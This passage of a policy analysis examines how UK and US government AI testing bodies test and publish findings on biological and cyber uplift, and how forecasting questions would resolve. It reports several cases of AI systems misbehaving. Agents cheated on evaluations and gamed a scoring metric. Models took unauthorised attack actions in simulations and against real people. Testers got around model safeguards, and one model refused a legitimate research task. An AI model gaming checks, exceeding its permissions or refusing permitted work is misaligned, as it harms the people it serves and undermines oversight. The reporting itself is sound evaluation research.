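The best argument for voluntary access is the depth of cooperation it has already produced. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what AISI received for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse:

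- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

OpenAI also disabled some of its protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's findings. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

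OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping this arrangement voluntary. Still, a regulator could more easily demand a copy of a model than demand that engineers rebuild it every week. A company will also probably disclose more to a body that keeps its secrets and can't fine it. This disclosure helps to fix the product, but the confidentiality leaves forecasters with less information.

*Transformer*, by contrast, argues that AI companies should not decide whether a model is safe to release. They can decline to take part in testing or ignore what the testers find, and the public has to take their word that the final product is safe. Payment is a further concern with private testers, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer them compensation, although both deny that it depends on the results. The Future of Life Institute lists no financial ties between OpenAI and either AISI or CAISI.

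In 2026 the closest thing to a general duty of access was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse the test data without their permission. But the developer can choose private evaluators, so the code doesn't guarantee access for AISI or CAISI. The AI Act, the law behind the code, separately lets the European Commission evaluate models and request access to them.

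American rules put more weight on disclosure. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the order does not require testing or let the government veto launches. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

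Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. The auditor will get all reasonably necessary materials, and the developer must post a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A fixed deadline would help forecasters, but the audit will check whether the developer has followed its safety framework, and a developer could do that fully while its model gave users considerable uplift.

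### Open-weight models

Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. The tester can take as long as its resources allow, can try to remove the safeguards itself, and doesn't have to show the developer a draft. The nonprofit METR's list of its model evaluations, in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, illustrates the difference. All 12 entries for OpenAI and Anthropic models are labeled "Partnership", while the three for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are labeled "No company involvement".

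Testers can also examine a closed model without the developer's help once it is on sale, but they then face the same safeguards and usage limits as other customers. They therefore have to choose between deep access, which comes with the developer's review, and a shallower test whose results they can publish freely. Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, allow both deep access and free publication, so the public record is likely to contain franker findings about them than about the leading American models. AISI and CAISI have jointly assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3.

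This can delay a YES even if the authority is willing to publish. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose a closed model released in January gives novices real uplift in cyber attacks, but AISI's finding stays private. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities will appear between May and August, and AISI can test it and publish the result without asking the developer. A question on whether AISI will report such uplift from any model would then resolve NO if the deadline were the end of April, but could resolve YES if it were the end of the year.

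## What the UK AI Security Institute tests and publishes

AISI tests far more than it publishes. For its first two years it shared results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as part of a ministry, not as an independent regulator. The institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, but its remit is broader than the new name suggests. In 2026, for example, it also published research on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

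AISI mostly publishes short blog posts, several a month in 2026, many of which summarise a longer paper. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is its only general overview. AISI plans regular editions, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 doesn't include a second one. A question that relies on the next edition could therefore reach its deadline before that edition is published.

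The report draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems, but AISI left the models and companies unlabelled because it wanted to show trends, not rank products. A resolver therefore can't use the report to settle a question about a particular model.

### The study of written protocols

The Trends Report's best-known biology result is the 4.7-fold rise in non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not report that any participants carried out their protocols. AISI rates AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It then had some protocols tried in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals, to check that the scale was realistic.

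Press coverage made the result sound stronger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, and that AISI had tested this in a wet lab. The second claim confuses a check on selected protocols with a test of the people. The first treats odds as if they were probabilities. If *p* is the share of the internet group that succeeded, the share of the AI group is

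4.7*p* / (1 + 3.7*p*)

AISI didn't publish *p*, so the table gives the result for several possible values.

| Internet group's success rate | AI group's success rate | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 |

"Almost five times more likely" is about right only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. A question that required AI to make novices at least three times as likely to succeed should resolve YES if fewer than about 15% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, and NO otherwise. The resolver has no way to find out that group's success rate. The Trends Report also omits the number of participants and the models they used.

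Zhang's reported 4.16-fold gain on computer-based biology problems needs the same care. Its confidence interval is for an odds ratio, and adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.4-fold gain.

Most of AISI's other biology and chemistry results compare AI with experts. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about why a biology experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models almost twice that. By mid-2025, models were also better than experts at diagnosing problems from photographs of laboratory work. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes, because they could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the right order.

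These results show what a model can do, but uplift depends on how much better people do with the model than without it. AISI also reported that novices succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks with an LLM's help, but it gave no success rate for novices without one, so that result doesn't measure uplift either.

### The Active Site trial

Far more is public about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues than about AISI's protocol study. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, registered the design before the work began and published the group sizes, the models and the results of every task. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and a stock list that included materials they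 didn't need, but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The LLM group could use every leading model from three companies, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off. Participants tried to make adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to deliver genes.

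Slightly fewer people finished the three core tasks with LLMs (5.2%) than without them (6.6%), but several secondary results favoured the LLM group:

- It succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.
- It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks.
- In a statistical model of how far people progressed, the probability that LLMs helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

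Participants were less impressed by the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems fair.

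### How both results can be true

AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 did not hold in the laboratory trial. The internet group's success rate on the core tasks was 6.6%, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean a rate of about 25%, or 19 of the 77 people with LLMs. Only four succeeded. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to about 17%, so an effect as large as AISI's estimate is very unlikely on these tasks. The lower end of AISI's interval, an odds ratio of 2.8, would imply 16.5%, which is just inside the trial's interval.

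The two results are compatible, because writing a protocol is only the first step. Suppose 20% of people with the internet and 54% of people with AI can write a feasible protocol, and one in ten of those who can write one could also carry it out. The final success rates would be 2% and 5.4%. In groups of 77, about two people would succeed with the internet and four with AI, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. Rodriguez and colleagues later showed that the models in the real trial also gave bad advice during the work, which would shrink the benefit further.

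The evidence conflicts more directly on whether greater use of AI leads to more success. AISI found that novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear link in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Neither finding shows cause and effect, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

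A question only about whether AI gives "novice uplift" could resolve either way on this evidence. The table shows how more specific questions would resolve.

| What the question requires | AISI's protocol study | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI are significantly better at writing feasible protocols | YES | Not measured |
| Novices with AI complete all the core lab tasks significantly more often | Not measured | NO |
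| AI significantly raises success on at least one main lab task, counting everyone | Not measured | NO |
| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | Not measured | YES |
| AI probably helps with a typical lab task (at least 80% probability) | Not measured | YES |

The result in the fourth row is fragile. Active Site tested only for a benefit from LLMs and got a p-value of 0.025 for cell culture. Testing for harm as well would roughly double that to 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The result in the last row relies on a model that the researchers chose after seeing the data.

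If the question names AISI as its only authority, the right-hand column doesn't count. The question would then resolve on the less detailed of the two studies, because a government body published it.

### Named models in cyber and biology

AISI is much more open about cyber capabilities. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, identifying the model by name. AISI found further improvement on hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It soon published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. A few months earlier, the Trends Report had described models as struggling with such exercises. In one nine-stage simulation, success rates were already low at the second and third stages.

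Posts like these would make it easy to resolve a question on whether AISI will report that a model has completed a simulated attack. But they describe what a model does alone, and the same model might help a beginner a great deal and an expert hacker very little. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. In the trial, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A question that names AISI should specify whether a finding counts if AISI paid for the study but another organisation published it.

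Some later posts that name models are about how the models behave rather than how skilled they are. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence of what the model tends to do without permission, so a resolver shouldn't treat it as a finding that the model helps human attackers.

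AISI published two biology papers on 26 October 2026, both naming the models studied. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild specialised biology software from a published description. Researchers from AISI and SecureBio gave each agent training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of a paper. They scored the rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure. On a tool that designs protein sequences, agents given the full paper averaged 109.5% with Claude Opus 5, 90.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and, among open-weight models, 92.0% with Kimi K3 and 76.7% with Qwen3.8. The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

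An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on the one measure that counted. On the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by looking up known protein structures instead of building a program to generate new ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues inspected the output and classed the attempts as failures, but a resolver who had seen only the scores would have recorded a success. The problem may be common, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

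The other paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models by removing viral proteins from the training data of the ESM-2 family. The filtered models performed worse on viral proteins, but further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, even for the largest model, for about $80. The abstract calls the safeguard "not durable" against such retraining, given modest computing resources and the relevant data. The summary in AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls it "not necessarily durable". A question about whether AISI considers the safeguard durable could resolve differently depending on which text the resolver reads.

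Neither paper compares people with and without AI, so neither could settle a question about human uplift. AISI's list of posts for 2026 includes cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 but no equivalent evaluations for biology.

AISI reasonably withholds details of its high-risk tests, because a detailed account of how novices used a named model to plan virus work might help someone repeat it. Developers' review of findings may also limit what it can publish. But an evaluator can be cautious and still name the model. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model exceeded all its human experts' scores on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a newer OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release,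 and published a summary on 2 December. It found no "distinct step change" in biological capability. AISI could publish a similar verdict on a named model without describing its tests, and forecasting questions could be resolved using that verdict.

### How the compute budget can decide a threshold

AI agents do tasks by producing text and commands, which testers measure in tokens (fragments of words). Testers normally cap the number of tokens because each one costs money. An agent that reaches the cap before finishing fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with a higher cap.

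AISI found in 2026 that agents also solve harder tasks when the token cap is higher, so the cap alone can determine whether a model meets a threshold. On a test of 100 hacking tasks, for example, a new model might solve 40 with a cap of one million tokens and 55 with a cap of ten million. A question that requires a model to solve half the tasks would resolve NO under the lower cap and YES under the higher one. An older model that tends to get stuck might solve 30 tasks under the lower cap and only 33 under the higher one. Raising the cap would then increase the new model's lead from 10 tasks to 22, making progress look faster even though neither model had changed.

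The software around a model has a similar effect. For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model on its cyber tasks, which raised the success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed. Two testers could therefore use the same model, tasks and cap and still get results on opposite sides of a threshold.

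As with o1's hacking challenges, the result can also depend on which attempts count. In *ReproBAIT*, Claude Opus 5, given the full paper, scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% in three attempts to rebuild the most complex tool, an average of 22.8%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempt because someone rebuilding a tool would probably try several times and keep the best version.

Low token caps make a question more likely to resolve NO even when a model could have met the threshold. AISI acknowledged in the Trends Report that it may underestimate what models can do because it doesn't maximise the computing power it gives them. In 2026, after work with the security company Irregular, it concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. If AISI raises its caps, the new results will be more accurate but harder to compare with the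 old ones. A question could then resolve YES in 2028 because of a model that would have met the threshold in 2026 under the new cap.

A question about novices should use a budget that a novice could afford, not the highest possible one, even though a state can spend millions on an attack. The attempts in *ReproBAIT* cost between about $13 and $31 each on average, depending on the tool, which almost anyone could afford. Human trials are similarly limited by their length. Active Site's LLM group was ahead at nearly every step when the eight-week trial ended, so a longer trial might have found more uplift.

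### Ministers and the wording of findings

AISI is part of the government, which could affect what it finds, how it describes its findings and when it publishes them. Readers can check the wording of the Trends Report's press release against the institute's technical text, which came out at the same time.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* overstates the laboratory result by saying that AI made laboratory work possible for people who could not have done it before. AISI had written only that novices can succeed at hard tasks with an LLM, and had published no figures for novices without one. A resolver who relied on the press release would see a stronger case for YES than the evidence supports.

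The release is more reassuring about safeguards than the technical text. It cites a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time AISI's experts needed to get around a model's safety rules, and describes "huge strides". The comparison in the Trends Report covers only two systems and only requests about biological misuse. The experts got around the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a method that was already public, while the second system took them more than seven hours. AISI added that progress had been much more limited for some other systems and types of request. The release does say that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies.

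The press release also leaves out the two passages most relevant to a question on biological uplift, which are the protocol study and AISI's conclusion that some barriers to risky research are eroding. Near the end, the government cautions that the report is not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". A resolver could cite that sentence to reject the Trends Report as evidence that AI has made attacks easier in practice, whatever its results.

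None of this suggests that ministers changed the findings. The less comfortable results stayed in the technical text, and the press release has errors in both directions. In 2026 AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The disclosure is some evidence of candour, although an incident affecting outsiders would have been hard to keep quiet.

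The institute's leaders are nevertheless close to the government. When the Trends Report came out, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont was its director then, and de Zoete and Burnikell have since replaced him. A minister who disliked a finding wouldn't need to alter it to affect how a question resolves, since delaying publication by a few months could push it past the question's deadline.

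The government also makes announcements about AI and biology outside AISI. On 24 October 2026, two days before AISI's biology papers, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a body that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. If the lab reported that AI had given novices uplift, the finding would not count for a question that named only AISI, but it probably would for one that named "the UK government".

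## US government testing and its changing names, leaders and publication rules

CAISI is the obvious American authority for a question on AI uplift because its staff test leading models themselves, but it has been unstable. A question written in January 2025, with a deadline at the end of 2026, could have named the US AI Safety Institute, as the body was then called. Before that deadline, the body dropped two names, lost at least two directors and stopped publishing model reviews.

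### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that national security had served as a guise for "censorship and regulations". The centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models.

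By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The first name had lasted about 19 months and the second about 16. Two intervals are too few to predict when the name will change again, but the Manifold question on CBRN uplift runs until the end of 2029, and its criteria still use the first name.

A new name causes more difficulty if the institute's work also changes. If CAISI were renamed and only wrote standards, while another agency tested models, a resolver would have to choose between the renamed body and the agency doing the tests. Question writers can settle that choice in advance with a successor clause.

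### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

The latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to official documents, websites and reports, according to a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIH interprets "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean what federal law already means by AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, a definition that would include an email spam filter.

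Giella notes that outside government, "super intelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and in December she still found confusion over the definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being.

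The change of vocabulary can cause questions to resolve wrongly as either yes or no. The table shows how several questions would resolve if CAISI, under its new name, stated in 2027 that "SI systems give novices substantial uplift in cyber attacks".

| What the question requires | Read word for word | Read for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of uplift by the "US AI Safety Institute" | NO | YES |
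| A finding by CAISI that "AI" gives novices uplift | NO | YES |
| A finding by CAISI that "large language models" give novices uplift | NO | Depends on which systems CAISI tested |
| A US agency's finding that "superintelligence" has made attacks easier | YES | NO |

The last row is the most dangerous, because reading its question literally gives a false YES that looks well documented. A forecaster who gave that question 2% in 2025, thinking it meant machines far beyond human ability, would get nearly the worst possible Brier score because officials had changed their wording.

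NIST's web pages mix the old and new terms. Staff last changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page has the new title but keeps its original publication date and still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". A resolver who relied on the publication date could conclude that NIST had a superintelligence programme in 2017. Archived copies are safer evidence than live pages for any question that depends on exact wording.

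Document numbers have changed too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft about automated tests of language models, and CAISI asked for comments on it early in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, announced a draft numbered SP 2400-801. A resolver who searched for "AI uplift" or looked through documents numbered "NIST AI" could miss the second draft, which is the most relevant to the subject.

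That draft is guidance on how to evaluate uplift, and is open for comment until 22 February. Its title implies that uplift exists, a complaint critics have made about the term itself, but the title is not a finding that novices have gained anything. The guidance could eventually help question writers more than a finding would, because they could require a future study to follow a published method.

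### Directors and supervisors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. Mitchell reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding, but the Associated Press says the government hired and then fired him. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration over military use of its models, but that doesn't establish why Burns lost the job.

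His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months in the job (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The department did not tell CyberScoop why he was leaving, but said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

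On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time Fall replaced Burns. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

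The Associated Press followed in November with a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they differ on how formal the arrangement is.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly between April and July, which makes it hard for forecasters to estimate how the agency usually acts. The move also makes authorship unclear. If CAISI's staff did the testing but the White House announced the result, a resolver would have no clear way to decide whether it counted as "a CAISI finding".

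### The halt on model reviews

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including Cairncross, directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

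Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He argued that open findings help independent researchers and the companies that build AI, and he valued CAISI's public reports on Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and asked only that it allow publication "to the extent possible", which would let it keep dangerous details secret. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd's letter came two months earlier.

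The letter evidently did not restore the earlier practice, because in November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad, since besides the November draft on uplift, CAISI helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. (NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) The document gives AI developers ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, the last of which is to share information publicly.

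So CAISI was still publishing advice on testing, but not its own test results. A question on whether CAISI will "publish guidance on uplift" could resolve YES during the halt, but a question on whether it will report uplift from a named model would probably resolve NO, regardless of what its testers had found.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Take again the imaginary cautious institute that announces real uplift 30% of the time and wrongly announces it 3% of the time. A forecaster who is 60% confident of uplift gives a 19% chance of YES. If the forecaster then learns that there is an even chance of a halt lasting until the deadline, both rates fall by half:

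P(YES) = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.096

The forecast drops to about 10% although the forecaster's view of AI has not changed. A YES would still raise the belief in uplift to 94%, but a NO would lower it only to 56%, whereas before the halt a NO would have lowered it to 52%.

This calculation assumes that a halt is equally likely whether or not uplift exists. The *Journal*'s account suggests otherwise, since it linked the direction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Suppose officials would halt publication 50% of the time if uplift were real and 30% of the time if it were not. News of a halt should then raise a 60% belief in uplift to 71%, but it would also lower the question's price, because a YES resolution would become less likely.

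However, one newspaper's unnamed sources are weak evidence for that inference. The same account describes officials competing over who should review models, and that dispute could stop publication even without an alarming test result.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that led to the halt dates from 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps.

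1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
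5. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Thirty days is still longer than the longest continuous access OpenAI reported giving outside testers of GPT-5.5, which was two to three weeks. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, while some people in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

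The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department's only role is to be one of the parties that the lead agencies consult, through the director of NIST, and BGR notes that the draft lacked even this. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal*.

The order's testing provisions also don't mention biology or chemistry. A model could greatly help someone grow a virus and still fall below the threshold, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model could also pass the threshold by attacking computers on its own, which would not show that it gives a novice uplift. Designation as a covered frontier model would therefore be a poor way to resolve a forecasting question about uplift, even if every designation were public.

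Nothing requires the assessments to be public. The order tells agencies to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and then says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Budd interprets this to mean that the director decides when to share an assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director decides which models to designate. The second reading better fits the list of officials whom the director must consult, but the wording is unclear enough that careful readers disagree.

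The Federation, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, do the assessments. This would probably make the designations more accurate, but it would help forecasters less, since the centres would report to the same agencies, which would still make the final decision.

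### What became public

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The public did learn that the tests cover hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

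By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) added that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had meanwhile sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages within days of the suit becoming news, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined in the autumn to produce key documents, despite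 its September agreement with the nonprofit.

A question on whether the government would "complete" a testing framework by early August could thus have resolved YES on an official's word alone, and no outsider could have checked whether the framework contained a workable test. A question that required the government to "release" or "publish" the framework would have resolved NO.

### Independence, money and standing

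Critics of White House involvement told the Associated Press that officials might politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons and alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. The administration promotes American AI companies and prefers voluntary rules, so it has a stake in CAISI's findings. A finding that a leading American model gives novices serious uplift would strengthen the case for regulation.

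Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the United States has far more leading AI companies. Randomised trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so on this budget CAISI will often have to settle for testing what a model can do alone. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

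Both readings can be right, because they concern different stages of the process. More money would raise the chance that CAISI tests a model and detects real uplift. White House control mainly affects whether anyone outside government hears about it, and the record on that is discouraging. Cairncross helped to order the halt, his office refused the framework documents, and he is one of the two officials to whom CAISI's staff would report. For example, if extra funding raised CAISI's chance of testing a model and finding real uplift from 40% to 70%, but the chance of publication fell from 50% to 20%, the chance of a public finding would drop from 20% to 14%. The government would know more, but a forecasting question would be more likely to resolve NO when the uplift was real.

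### Withheld findings and altered ones

The evidence that the government has withheld findings is fairly strong. The *Journal*'s account of the June direction relied on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press later confirmed that the reports had stopped, and a senator wrote to the two officials concerned about the matter. The White House acknowledged that a finished text of the framework existed but declined to describe it. It is less clear whether the withheld material includes any findings about uplift, or how many.

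These accounts contain no evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The critics are warning about what could happen, and neither the June direction nor the new reporting lines required CAISI's staff to change a result. The dismissal of one director and the unexplained resignation of another aren't evidence of altered findings either. Secrecy makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, since outsiders can't compare a published report with a private one they haven't seen.

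Altering a finding would damage a question more than withholding it. Forecasters who know about the halt can allow for withheld findings, but readers would take an altered finding as evidence. If officials changed "substantial uplift" to "no significant uplift", the question would resolve NO based on an apparently good source. Someone else could notice the discrepancy if CAISI had tested the model jointly with AISI or if the model were open-weight, but probably nobody could if it were an unreleased American model that only the US government had tested.

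### Other American authorities

A question writer might try to avoid CAISI's instability by naming another part of the government. The best-known candidate on biological and chemical weapons is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Biden's October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commissioned a DHS report on AI and CBRN threats, and DHS released it in June 2024.

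DHS concluded that advances in AI could create new risks by lowering barriers for attackers at every skill level. It warned that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous outcomes more likely, whether accidental or deliberate. It also expected AI to help prevent and respond to such threats. These judgments about what might happen came largely from consulting experts, and the report did not measure how much AI improved people's performance. The report would support a YES on whether DHS considers AI a potential CBRN risk, but not on whether AI had already given novices uplift.

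The same order led to a March 2025 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It found that the specialised biological AI tools of the time could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. A resolver who cited the study in 2026 would therefore be relying on an eminent source that was partly out of date. The National Academies are also a private nonprofit institution, so their finding might not count for a question that requires one from "the US government".

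Neither document commits anyone to a follow-up. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including any instruction to revisit the subject. The October guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA mentions the "advanced cyber capabilities" of the newest systems, but it covers agents that act without instructions, not people who use AI to carry out cyber attacks. A question that accepted a finding from any federal agency would depend less on what happens to CAISI, but its resolver would have to decide whether passing remarks like this one count as findings, and most of them don't.

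## Whether governments judge foreign and domestic models alike

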